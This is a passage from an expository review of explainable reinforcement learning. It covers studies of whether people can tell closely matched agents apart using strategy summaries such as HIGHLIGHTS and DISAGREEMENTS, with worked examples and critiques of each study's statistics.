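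One likely reason is upsets. Across the tournament, the lower-ranked agent won 16% of games. Someone who watched each of the fifteen pairs once would see two or three upsets on average and could not tell which games they were. About a quarter of the 34 games P04 watched were upsets. In one, Agent 6 beat Agent 1, which happened only 25 times in 1,000 tournament games, but P04 also saw Agent 1 beat Agent 6 four times. P10 saw Agent 1 play only once, when it lost to Agent 3, an upset that occurs about one time in six. P10 suspected that the result was an upset and wished for one more game.

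The people who studied games closely wrote more perceptive comments, but what they learned about an agent from its charts did not necessarily show how it differed from the others. P02 spotted an agent passing up a winning move, and P10 noticed that an agent had not given a winning move a score of 100%. P10's observation was correct but did not help with ranking, because the undamaged original agent makes the same kind of error.

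The study can't establish whether people should watch more games and spend less time on explanations. Participants chose how to spend their time, so those who watched many games may have been quicker or more comfortable with the task to begin with. The researchers also drew the line between the groups after the sessions, and the groups are tiny. Randomly splitting the nine losses into groups of four and five would give the group of four a total as low as that of the four participants who watched many games about one time in 21. That is suggestive, but the advantage comes largely from two of those four. The other two each had a loss of 4, the same as two of the participants who watched fewer games.

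Participants who watched many games didn't necessarily ignore the charts. P04, for example, kept one on screen for nearly the whole session. But the four who watched many games wrote little about the charts. Only one wrote anything that the researchers counted as interpreting an explanation, and three times on average, they either answered that nothing in the explanation had helped them or left the question blank. Yet they pointed at the charts and seemed to look at them. The charts may have helped in ways the participants didn't write down, or the participants may have mostly gone by who won.

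### Putting a number on explanation resolution

Dodge and colleagues grouped participants by chart to demonstrate how to compute explanation resolution, counting every chart that a person had used at least half as often as their most-used one. They prefer ranking loss to the number of exactly correct placements because ranking loss seems closer to a microscope's ability to separate neighbouring points.

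Scores Through-Time ranks first in that calculation only because of P04. The other three people in its group had losses of 4, 6 and 4, an average of 4.7. Without P04, the chart would have ranked behind every combination except the one used only by P01. The researchers point out that a real comparison would have assigned people to charts.

In chapter 7 of his dissertation, Dodge repeats the calculation with assigned charts, using the follow-up experiment with 87 people. The new software could show all three charts at once, and it kept everyone to the same time per game by locking the screen until they entered a password. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked what they had been shown.

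| Charts shown | Mean ranking loss | Mean liking |
|---|---|---|
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 3.60 | 5.20 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 3.80 | 4.44 |
| None | 3.82 | 2.91 |
| Through-Time | 4.36 | 5.08 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 4.40 | 5.56 |
| All three | 4.55 | 4.82 |
| Best-to-Worst | 4.60 | 4.00 |
| On-the-Board | 4.73 | 3.91 |

Dodge points out that the two best groups each had a pair of charts, and that Scores On-the-Board did worst alone but was part of both pairs. He suggests that two charts help people answer different questions, and that finding the single best explanation is probably the wrong goal.

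These numbers are weak evidence that the charts made a difference. If people's losses vary about as much as those of random rankings, the average for a group of eleven will vary by about 0.6 by chance. The best and worst of eight such groups would then typically differ by about 1.8 even if the charts had no effect. The actual difference is 1.13, and the chapter reports no significance tests.

Across all the groups, people could tell these agents apart a little. Their losses averaged about 4.2, compared with 5 for guessing, and with 87 people that difference is too large to put down to luck. There is no sign that the charts helped them do this, since the group without charts did better than average.

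Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, describe what seem to be the same sessions, with the same eight groups and timed locks but 86 participants. They add that each task consisted of four games and that everyone saw the same moves. This is good practice, because no group can do better just by seeing fewer upsets. But four agents form six pairs, so at least two pairs never played each other, and four results would not be enough even to separate Agents 1 and 6 of the original study by the standard above. Participants could learn so little from the scores that an effective explanation had plenty of room to make a difference.

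### Prediction with partial credit

Many researchers test whether an explanation works by asking people to predict an agent's next move rather than rank agents. Koujalgi and colleagues used this method on the same tic-tac-toe board, where a prediction means choosing one of 36 squares. Participants watched an agent called Sky play three games and then made four predictions during a fourth.

The predictions were almost useless for comparing explanations when scored only as right or wrong. Of the 86 participants, 10 were right on the first question, 3 on the second, 3 on the third and 80 on the fourth. Random guessing would produce two or three correct answers per question, so the second and third questions were too hard to distinguish between participants. The fourth, where Sky had a winning move, was too easy. Many of the wrong answers were sensible, though. On the second question, 62% of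 participants chose one of the four squares Sky rated highest.

The researchers therefore give partial credit based on the agent's own scores. "Loss in value" is the score of the agent's move minus that of the predicted move. "Loss in rank" is the number of places between the two moves when all 36 squares are sorted by score. On the first question, Sky scored its best square at 0.2118 and the runner-up at 0.2009. On the second, the scores were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the runner-up gives a loss in rank of one both times, but the loss in value is 0.0109 on the first question and 0.0427 on the second, where Sky's top two scores were further apart. A third measure treats a group's predictions as votes and compares the resulting list of squares with the agent's own.

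Scoring the answers with partial credit revealed one significant difference between the groups, while right-or-wrong scoring had revealed none. On the first question, people who had Scores On-the-Board with Scores Best-to-Worst missed by 15.4 places on average, compared with 10.6 for people without charts and 5.1 for those with Scores Through-Time alone. The evidence is weak (p = 0.042, on one of four questions). It also seems inconsistent with the ranking results, where the same pair of charts came second out of eight. If these were the same people, either predicting an agent's moves is a different skill from judging its quality, or both results are due to chance. The researchers also rescored the 4-Towers experiment, in which 124 people had predicted 14 decisions with four options each, and found no significant differences between its groups.

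Ranking tests more directly than prediction whether people can compare closely matched agents. A person can predict an agent's moves without knowing whether the moves are good, and partial credit makes this worse by rewarding people for naming moves that a bad agent overrates. But ranking loss could weigh errors by their size, as partial credit does. P03 and P06 each swapped two pairs of neighbours and had a loss of 4. The gaps between the swapped agents total 1,642 tournament wins for P03 and 1,354 for P06. Ranking loss treats these errors as equally bad, although P06 confused agents that were closer in quality.

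In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used partial credit to compare two versions of an explanation with 69 people, who each made 17 predictions. The versions differed visibly on one prediction under right-or-wrong scoring and on six under partial credit. The newer version included a list of the agent's five best-scoring options for the move it had just made. This list seemed to help on three of the six predictions, when the game was continuing much as before. On the other three, the latest move had changed the situation, and the list misled people into choosing outdated moves from it.

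That experiment used different explanations of a single agent, so it did not measure how well people can tell agents apart. Researchers outside this group do not seem to have published any measurements of explanation resolution.

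## Summaries of an agent's most important moments

In the tic-tac-toe ranking study, participants had to choose which games to watch and which moves to focus on. A strategy summary can spare users that choice by showing only moments when the agent's decision mattered a great deal.

### How to build a summary

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) describes a method that later researchers have used as a baseline. The program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in a simulator and scores each state for importance. A state is important if a bad choice there would greatly reduce the agent's reward, according to its own Q-values. The program keeps a short list of the highest-scoring states. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if it scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the program saves a clip of what happened just before and after each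 listed state.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 simulations per agent and kept five clips, each 40 steps long and ending ten steps after the important state. To keep clips from overlapping, it skipped the 50 steps after each state it added, so it could miss a crucial moment that came soon after a mildly important one.

The highest-scoring states are often so similar that the viewer sees five nearly identical clips. Amir and Amir therefore built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. A less important state can then stay on the list because it is unlike the others.

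### Three ways to score a moment

Researchers have used at least three rules to score a state s. HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the Q-value of the worst action from that of the best:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average over all actions, and call a state critical if the result is above a chosen threshold:

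importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a)

Amitai and Amir use a rule that they credit to Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a study that also added saliency maps to summaries. It subtracts the Q-value of the second-best action:

importance(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The rules can disagree about which moments to show. The table applies them to invented Q-values for a self-driving car with four possible actions.

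| Situation | Move right | Keep lane | Move left | Brake hard | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exit it needs, on the right | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| Stopped car ahead, free lanes on both sides | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.90 | **0.45** | 0.04 |
| Truck alongside, on the left | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.72 | **0.95** | 0.30 | 0.02 |
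| Empty road | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

For the stopped car, for example, the four Q-values average 0.45, so the score under the averaging rule is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45.

Each rule ranks a different situation as the most important. Best minus worst ranks the truck first because steering into it would be a disaster. But no competent driver would consider doing so, so the clip would show a car driving straight ahead. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness in their rule, which they say may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one.

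Best minus second best gives the exit the highest score, because one action there is clearly best. But it gives a very low score to the stopped car, the most dangerous moment in the table, because the agent can swerve either way. The rule would also work badly for an agent with very fine control. Huang and colleagues divided their simulated car's steering into 200 possible actions, and in most situations the second-best action is presumably almost as good as the best. Averaging over all the actions avoids that problem and puts less weight on a single terrible option.

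All three rules depend on the agent's own estimates. If a car has never learned that red lights matter, its Q-values at a red light will be close together, and the red light won't appear in its summary. Amir and Amir suggest that combining the importance scores of several agents might help.

### Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents that play a version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time. Eating a ghost is worth 200 points, compared with 10 for an ordinary pellet. To produce agents of different quality, the researchers stopped training after 200, 400 or 2,000 episodes. These agents scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively.

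Forty people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took part in the first experiment. After a tutorial and a quiz on the rules, each participant saw nine pairs of summaries and chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus each time they picked the better one. The pairs covered every combination of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random moments, and the first clips the agent produced, which resembles watching an agent until you run out of time. Every summary had five clips of the same length and left out the score, so the three kinds differed in which moments they showed but not in how much material they contained.

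A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries. Amir and Amir show the success rates for each pair only as bars in a chart, and compare the methods using statistical tests.

| Training episodes | Gap in average score | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS |
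|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 470 | no significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS better | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV better |
| 400 and 2,000 | 1,094 | HIGHLIGHTS better | HIGHLIGHTS better | no significant difference |
| 200 and 2,000 | 1,564 | no significant difference | HIGHLIGHTS better | no significant difference |

The results of the first experiment look like a textbook case of the three ranges of quality gap. Choosing the clips well made a significant difference only for the middle pair. Amir and Amir explain that the closest pair was hard with any summary, while the widest gap was easy to see even in random clips. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that the significant result was for the difficult pair, but their explanation only makes sense for the middle one.)

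In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs, so the earlier pattern did not hold. HIGHLIGHTS also won on all three when the researchers pooled the data from both experiments. They found no sign that its advantage depended on which agents people were comparing. The differences between pairs in the first experiment may have been due to the small number of participants.

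Across all pairs in the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 3 compared with random clips. Someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 82% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

The results for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV support the hypothesis better. It significantly improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the pair of agents closest in quality, where it multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing correctly to about 81%. We would expect this if agents of similar quality require more carefully chosen clips. But a significant result for one pair and not for the other two doesn't prove that the effects differed, and people may have done so well on the easier pairs that they had little room to improve.

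The result may also depend on one clip in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent, in which a ghost eats Pac-Man. Participants often gave this as their reason for choosing the other agent. Amir and Amir mention clips varying between participants only for the random summaries, so everyone who judged this pair with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV probably saw Pac-Man die. New simulations could have produced a summary without that clip. Testing how well the method works in general would require showing different people different summaries of the same agent.

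The opening clips caused the most surprising mistakes. They misled people most about the pair with the widest quality gap, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game sooner than the weaker agent's. People may therefore prefer a much weaker agent if the clips happen to show it playing carefully and the stronger one taking risks.

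Participants often couldn't tell when a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, they were better at choosing between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes when they saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries instead of random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out, so even a poor one can seem sufficient.

### Two driving policies with similar crash rates

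Even the closest pair of Pac-Man agents differed by about 20% in average score. Huang and colleagues studied two much closer policies for steering a simulated car along a highway full of slower traffic. On average, the policy trained for 10,000 rounds crashed once every 700 time steps, and the one trained for 3,000 rounds crashed once every 640. Many of the crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake.

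A viewer could not detect this difference by counting crashes over a short drive. If crashes are independent, a viewer who picks the policy with fewer crashes would need to watch each policy for about 450,000 time steps to be right 95% of the time. By then the viewer would have seen around 1,350 crashes.

The two policies had similar crash rates, but the less-trained one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled well. Huang and colleagues hoped that critical states would reveal such weaknesses. They ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and took the 10% of states that scored highest under the averaging rule. They then sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed how the policy behaved in the top-scoring state from each group.

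The study had 60 participants in three groups. One group saw the critical states, another saw the policies in randomly chosen states, and the third watched each policy drive for a minute. Everyone rated their trust in both policies and how likely they would be to take control from the car in each of nine traffic situations. They did not have to say which policy was better. The researchers regarded a participant's trust as appropriate if it was higher for the better policy.

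People who saw the critical states tended to trust the better policy more, though the difference was not statistically significant. But across the seven situations in which the car's choice mattered, they were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups were not.

That p-value probably overstates the evidence. The analysis treats a participant's seven answers about a policy as largely independent, although someone who distrusts a car in one situation is likely to distrust it in the next. The researchers also knew that the worse policy could not handle two of the situations. Still, the results suggest that a few well-chosen moments can reveal a difference that would take an enormous number of crashes to detect. The study did not measure how many people could have named the better policy.

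Seeing critical states also made people less inclined to take control from either policy. This is useful when the better policy is driving, but a passenger in the car with the worse one might have been safer trusting it less.

An earlier experiment in the same paper looked at which faults people notice in a summary. Huang and colleagues made up sets of critical states for a player of Pong, a simple video game about returning a ball with a paddle, and divided 72 people among six versions of the study. People trusted the player much less if a clip showed it making the wrong move. Their trust ratings did not fall when a set left out an important kind of moment, as if the player did not treat it as important. The researchers had hoped that people would notice such omissions, since a car that doesn't treat red lights as important is dangerous. But a missing clip is hard to notice, especially for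 someone who doesn't know what a good summary should contain.

### Why two good agents can look alike

Amitai and Amir ran a preliminary experiment with agents that play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They found HIGHLIGHTS summaries useful for comparing agents that differed substantially in skill (details are in their paper's appendix). But in their main experiment, where all the agents played reasonably well, people struggled to pick the better one from the same kind of summary.

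They argue that the method makes good agents look alike, as when Blair, the car buyer, watches two cars take the same exit. Suppose the first car is the one in the table above, and the second weaves from lane to lane whenever the road is empty because it estimates 0.71 for changing lanes and 0.70 for staying put. The first car's estimates are reversed, so it drives straight. The cars behave differently for most of the journey, but the best-minus-second-best rule gives these moments a score of 0.01 for both cars, the lowest in the table, so neither summary includes them.

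The weaving could matter more than the exits. If the first car's estimates are correct, each needless lane change reduces reward by 0.01, so 60 of them reduce it as much as driving past the exit once. The scoring rules measure only how much is at stake in one decision, not how often such decisions come up. Amir and Amir recognised this limitation in 2018 and proposed that summaries reflect how likely the agent is to encounter each state.

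These summaries expose weak agents more easily than strong ones. A badly trained car might drive past the exit, which would be obvious from the clip, or it might treat an unimportant moment as critical. Better agents make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high, and the remaining differences between them are more likely to lie in moments that the program leaves out. The summaries can therefore be a poor way to compare competent agents.

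If the program added more clips from the list, Blair would have to watch many more exits, stopped cars and trucks before reaching an empty road. Requiring variety, as HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does, would include an empty road sooner. But real driving involves far more than four kinds of situation, and a summary of five clips could easily miss the one in which the cars differ.

Two good agents can produce different summaries. The two driving policies in Huang and colleagues' study had similar crash rates, but the worse one treated some harmless situations as critical, and people who saw the critical states responded differently to the two policies. The problem arises when both agents are right about which moments matter and what to do in them. Even then, Blair might prefer one car because its clips happen to show lighter traffic.

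Amir and Amir had already suggested a way around this in their 2018 paper. They wrote that showing the states in which two agents would act differently might be more helpful to someone comparing them.

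## Summaries of the moments where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir's DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs two agents through the same simulation, finds the states where they would act differently, and turns the most important ones into short clips. Each clip shows both agents on one screen.

### Finding the disagreements

One agent, the Leader, acts normally while the program checks at every step what the other agent, the Disagreer, would have done. Suppose Blair has narrowed the choice to Car A and Car B, and Car A is the Leader first.

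1. Car A drives through a simulated journey. In each state, the program looks up the action that each car's policy would choose. Both cars always take the action with their highest Q-value, so neither choice is random.
2. While the two choices match, Car A drives on. When they differ, the program saves the state.
3. Car B takes over from the saved state and drives for a fixed number of steps, and the program records its path.
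4. The program rewinds to the saved state and lets Car A continue to the next disagreement. It now has both cars' paths from the same point.
5. After ten journeys, the program scores each pair of paths for importance and keeps the top five.
6. The cars swap roles, and the program makes a second summary with Car B in the lead.

The swap matters because the Leader determines which situations come up. If Car A always takes the motorway, a summary in which only Car A leads shows no back roads, even if Car B would spend most of its time on them.

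Each Frogger clip covers ten states: four before the split, the split itself and five after it. To avoid repetition, the program rejects a clip that begins or ends in the same state as one already chosen, or that shares more than three states with it. It also rejects clips in which the two paths have rejoined by the second-to-last state.

### Scoring a disagreement

The program scores a disagreement by comparing where the two cars' paths lead. Amitai and Amir decided against relying on a single state, scoring only how bad each car estimates the other's action to be at the moment of the split, because those estimates may be wrong. For example, one car might prefer to pass a slow vehicle on the left and the other on the right. Each might have a very low Q-value for the other's choice, yet both could end up in the same place a few seconds later.

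It first puts each agent's Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values that the agent has for any action in any state:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) ÷ (max Q − min Q)

An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and the program adds the two agents' values together:

V(s) = max Q′<sub>A</sub>(s, a) + max Q′<sub>B</sub>(s, a)

The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the values of the last states on the two paths:

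importance = |V(last state on A's path) − V(last state on B's path)|

Suppose, as an invented example, that Car A's Q-values range from −20 to 80 and Car B's from 0 to 5. Both cars are behind a truck shortly before the exit. Car A overtakes, and its path ends alongside the truck with little room left to get back over. In that state, Car A's highest Q-value is 40 and Car B's is 1, which rescale to (40 + 20) ÷ 100 = 0.60 and 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20, for a total of 0.80. Car B stays behind the truck, and its path ends with the exit straight ahead. In that state, the highest Q-values are 70 and 4.5, which both rescale to 0.90, for a total of 1.80. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two totals, 1.00 out of a possible 2.

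The table compares this disagreement with two others. Each sum gives Car A's value for the state first and Car B's second.

| Disagreement | Where Car A ends up | Where Car B ends up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake the truck before the exit, or stay behind it | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Pass a slow car on the left, or on the right | 0.82 + 0.80 = 1.62 | 0.81 + 0.80 = 1.61 | 0.01 |
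| Take the fast lane, or the quiet lane | 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 | 0.35 + 0.85 = 1.20 | 0.00 |

In the first row, even by Car A's own estimates, Car B ended up in the better place. The score is highest in cases like this, where both agents' estimates agree on which path turned out worse, so it is a sensible score for identifying the weaker agent.

The third row shows a kind of disagreement that the score misses. Car A's designers might have rewarded speed and Car B's designers distance from other traffic, so each car assigns a high value to its own lane and a low value to the other's. These values cancel out, and the program treats the disagreement as unimportant, although it may be what Blair wants to know about.

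The score also ignores what happens before the end of each path. If a car frightens a cyclist and then settles into a good lane, the score reflects only the good lane. Amitai and Amir tested several other ways to score a pair of paths but used this one in their user studies.

### The Frogger experiment

Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents by Q-learning, a basic method in which an agent improves its Q-values by trial and error. The Expert trained for 2,000 episodes and averaged 110,000 points. LimitedVision also trained for 2,000 episodes but was worse at perceiving oncoming cars, and averaged 55,000. Mid-range had normal perception but trained for only 1,000 episodes, and averaged 50,000.

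Seventy-four people recruited through Mechanical Turk were randomly assigned to two groups. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary video for each agent, made with the best-minus-second-best rule. The other saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos for each pair of agents, one with each agent in the lead. Every video had five clips.

After quizzes on the game and on the type of summary, participants judged all three pairs in random order. They could replay the videos as often as they liked before choosing the better agent, explaining the choice and rating their confidence. They received 3 dollars plus a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Participants didn't know that the same agent appeared in more than one pair.

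The DISAGREEMENTS group chose the better agent significantly more often for all three pairs. The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart, but Amitai and Amir gave effect sizes in an earlier version. They used the rank-biserial correlation, which for right-or-wrong answers equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

| Pair | Average scores | Ratio of scores | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS (percentage points) | p |
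|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and Mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 2.2 | 49 | 0.000017 |
| Expert and LimitedVision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 2.0 | 49 | 0.000016 |
| LimitedVision and Mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 1.1 | 24 | 0.018 |

These effects are so large that, since no group can be right more than 100% of the time, the HIGHLIGHTS group was right at most 51% of the time about the two pairs that included the Expert. Its members would have done about as well, or better, by guessing at random, even though the Expert scored twice as much as the other agents.

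Participants' comments suggest why. Several thought the Expert looked indecisive, which Amitai and Amir attribute to one clip in which its frog hops back and forth between logs. People in the DISAGREEMENTS group could compare the two agents' routes directly, and one wrote that the Expert was "pushing ahead further".

Users' confidence and their satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have had little reason to prefer the summaries that worked much better.

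### The advantage did not grow as the gap shrank

The DISAGREEMENTS summaries made the least difference for LimitedVision and Mid-range, whose scores differ by about a tenth. Their advantage was half as large for this pair as for the other two. If close competitors need finer explanations, it should have been largest for this pair.

This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. With 74 people, a 25-point difference between two such advantages would occur about one time in ten even if the summaries helped equally with every pair. The misleading clip of the Expert also affected both of the wider pairs, so much of the 49-point advantage may come from avoiding that one clip, which the HIGHLIGHTS program happened to select. The Expert doesn't appear in the closest pair, so 24 points is the better guide to how much the method helps in general.

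Amitai and Amir originally predicted that people would struggle with HIGHLIGHTS summaries of agents "of similar skill", but changed this to "of decent skill" in the published version. The published wording fits the experiment better, since in two of the three pairs one agent scores twice as high as the other. Those pairs show that people can miss a large quality gap between two competent agents when the clips don't reveal it.

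The order of the closest pair is uncertain, because each agent's average comes from only ten games. Amitai and Amir don't report how much scores varied between games. If the standard deviation was 20,000 points and LimitedVision really was 5,000 points better on average, ten-game averages would rank the two agents in the wrong order nearly three times in ten. Reducing that to one time in twenty would take almost 90 games each, which is easy with a simulator. Some of the participants marked wrong on this pair might therefore have been right.

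### More footage, or better footage?

Both groups watched ten short clips per pair, so the number of clips doesn't explain why the DISAGREEMENTS group did better. But the groups' videos differed in several ways at once. DISAGREEMENTS chose different moments and showed the two agents together, starting from the same state. Amitai and Amir also slowed the DISAGREEMENTS videos down, because two frogs are harder to follow than one.

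The DISAGREEMENTS group also saw somewhat more of each agent. A HIGHLIGHTS video shows one agent for 50 states, in five clips of ten. The DISAGREEMENTS group saw each agent lead for 50 states and then, in the second video, act alone for the last five states of five more clips, for a total of 75. This alone seems unlikely to have produced a 49-point advantage, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

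The results therefore suggest that relevant contrast helps more than the amount of detail, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the choice of moments and how much from putting the agents side by side. Showing some people the same disagreement clips one agent at a time would separate the two effects. Two later studies showed everyone the agents side by side and varied only the situation.

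### Robots crossing a crowd

*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) extended the approach to agents with continuous actions. A Frogger agent has four possible moves, so two agents often choose the same one. Two robots that can move at any speed in any direction will almost never choose exactly the same action, so practically every state becomes a disagreement. The program could ignore small differences, but someone would have to set a threshold for each application, and the summary might depend heavily on it.

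Du and colleagues instead search for whole scenes in which the two robots behave very differently. They put each robot in its own copy of the simulation, with the same surroundings. A search program using Monte Carlo tree search controls events around the robots but not the robots themselves. It tries many sequences of events and concentrates on the ones that score well.

At each step, a scene earns points for the difference between the robots' actions a and b, which are lists of numbers:

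action difference = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …

Scoring each step isn't enough by itself, because two robots that alternate between opposite moves would earn a high score at every step while hardly drifting apart. So when either robot reaches its goal, the scene earns a further reward, calculated in the same way from the difference between the robots' final states. The search therefore favours scenes in which one robot arrives while the other is still far away, a difference viewers can easily understand.

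Du and colleagues tested the method on a robot that has to cross a space with ten people without touching anyone. They took three snapshots of it during training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. For each pair of snapshots, they compared the scenes from the search with ordinary scenes, in which the surroundings changed at random.

The 40 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first judged single pairs of robots, then watched a clip of each pair and ranked all three robots. Judging by the totals, everyone saw both kinds of scene.

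| Kind of scene | Chose the better of two robots | Ranked all three correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65 of 120 judgements (54%) | 12 of 40 people (30%) |
| From the search | 114 of 120 judgements (95%) | 26 of 40 people (65%) |
| Guessing | 50% | 17% |

People judged pairs about as well as by guessing when the scenes were random, but they were almost always right when the scenes came from the search. Both kinds of scene showed two robots side by side, so the improvement must come from the choice of scene.

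People ranked the robots less accurately than the pair results would predict. If people get 5% of pairs wrong, at most 15% of them can have made a mistake in any of the three pairs, so at least 85% should rank the robots correctly, but only 65% did. The ranking task used different starting points and goals from the first task, so its clips may have been less clear, or people may find it harder to combine three comparisons than to make them one at a time.

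Combining comparisons gets much harder with more agents, because both methods compare agents in pairs. Six agents, as in the tic-tac-toe study, form 15 pairs. DISAGREEMENTS makes two videos per pair, so Blair would have to watch 30 videos and keep track of the results.

After ranking the robots, participants said whether it had been easy to tell neighbouring ones apart. Their answers fit the hypothesis about detail better than the study's other results. For the worst and middle robots, about 80% agreed that it was easy with random scenes and about 70% with scenes from the search. For the middle and best robots, 35% agreed with random scenes and about 80% with scenes from the search. The second pair has a smaller reward gap (5.0 against 6.5), and both robots in it are fairly good. Du and colleagues conclude that ordinary viewing becomes less informative as agents improve, because better agents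 behave alike in most scenes.

That explanation is plausible, but people can find a comparison easy and still get it wrong. Participants answered about the robots they had ranked as worst, middle and best, and with random scenes 70% of them had the order wrong. Most of them still said that the bottom two were easy to tell apart. The published accuracy figures combine all the pairs, so they can't show whether the search helped more with the closer pair. The two gaps are also too similar to say much about the effect of gap size.

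### Judging whether an update helped

An agent's versions before and after an update may be much closer in quality than two rival products. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people can tell whether such an update made the agent better or worse. Their agent moves around a grid, gaining 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step.

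Participants watched the agent play on one board and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then proposed a new policy from a set of six trained in advance, choosing the available one that best matched the corrections so far. Participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. They did this five times, knowing that the new policy could be worse. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 different boards.

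Three groups saw the demonstration on different boards: 62 people on the board they had just given corrections on, 76 on a random one, and 73 on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The group that saw the most contrasting board chose the better policy significantly more often than either of the others. (A fourth group of 69 received each update automatically and made no choice.)

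People who saw the most contrasting board did better than those who saw the familiar board, almost entirely because they were better at judging updates that made the agent worse. They judged these updates correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the group that saw the familiar board. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. Someone who assumes this will accept a good update whatever the demonstration shows, so the demonstration only matters when the update is bad.

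The familiar board was better for the narrower question of whether the update had improved play on that particular board. When it had, people who watched the familiar board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for people who watched the most contrasting board. Similarly, if Blair drove only one route to work, it would make sense to compare the two cars on that route.

The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The test statistic for the main comparison is larger than it could be with one score per person, so the researchers must have counted each person's repeated choices separately, although those choices are unlikely to be independent. But a difference of 30 points is big enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

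A more serious limitation is that the program needed the policies' true scores to find the most contrasting board. An interface that has those scores could display them instead. DISAGREEMENTS uses only the agents' own Q-values, which makes the task harder and closer to what a real tool would have to do.

Solomon and colleagues' study is good evidence that the choice of situation matters even when everything else about the demonstration stays the same. But they split their results by whether an update helped, not by how much, so the study doesn't show whether the choice matters more for closely matched policies.

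Few other researchers have worked on this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists many works on summarising policies but only two on comparing them. Newer kinds of summary, including the written ones that *From Actions to Words* (2025) tests against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, still tend to describe one agent at a time.

### Dramatic differences and frequent ones

There is a good mathematical reason to look at disagreements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on training AI systems with human feedback, uses a result that Kakade and Langford published in 2002, the performance difference lemma. For two agents that don't choose at random, and leaving aside any discount on later rewards, it can be written as

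J(B) − J(A) = Σ n(s) × [Q<sub>A</sub>(s, b) − Q<sub>A</sub>(s, a)]

Here J is an agent's average total reward, n(s) is the average number of times Car B reaches state s per journey, and a and b are the actions the two cars choose in that state. Q<sub>A</sub> is the true expected reward from taking an action once and then driving like Car A, not the car's estimate of it. The bracket is zero wherever the cars choose the same action. The entire quality gap therefore comes from states where they disagree, so a summary can leave out all other states without losing any information about the gap.

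But the formula also includes how often each disagreement happens, which neither DISAGREEMENTS nor HIGHLIGHTS takes into account. Suppose that Car B makes 60 needless lane changes per journey and loses 0.01 on each, as before. On one journey in ten it also meets an icy bridge, where it gains 0.50 over Car A by slowing down when Car A doesn't. Per journey, Car B loses 60 × 0.01 = 0.60 from the lane changes and gains an average of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 from the bridge, so Car A is better by 0.55. Yet the bridge would probably appear in the program's simulations and come first in the summary, and Blair would see Car B driving more sensibly in the most dramatic clip.

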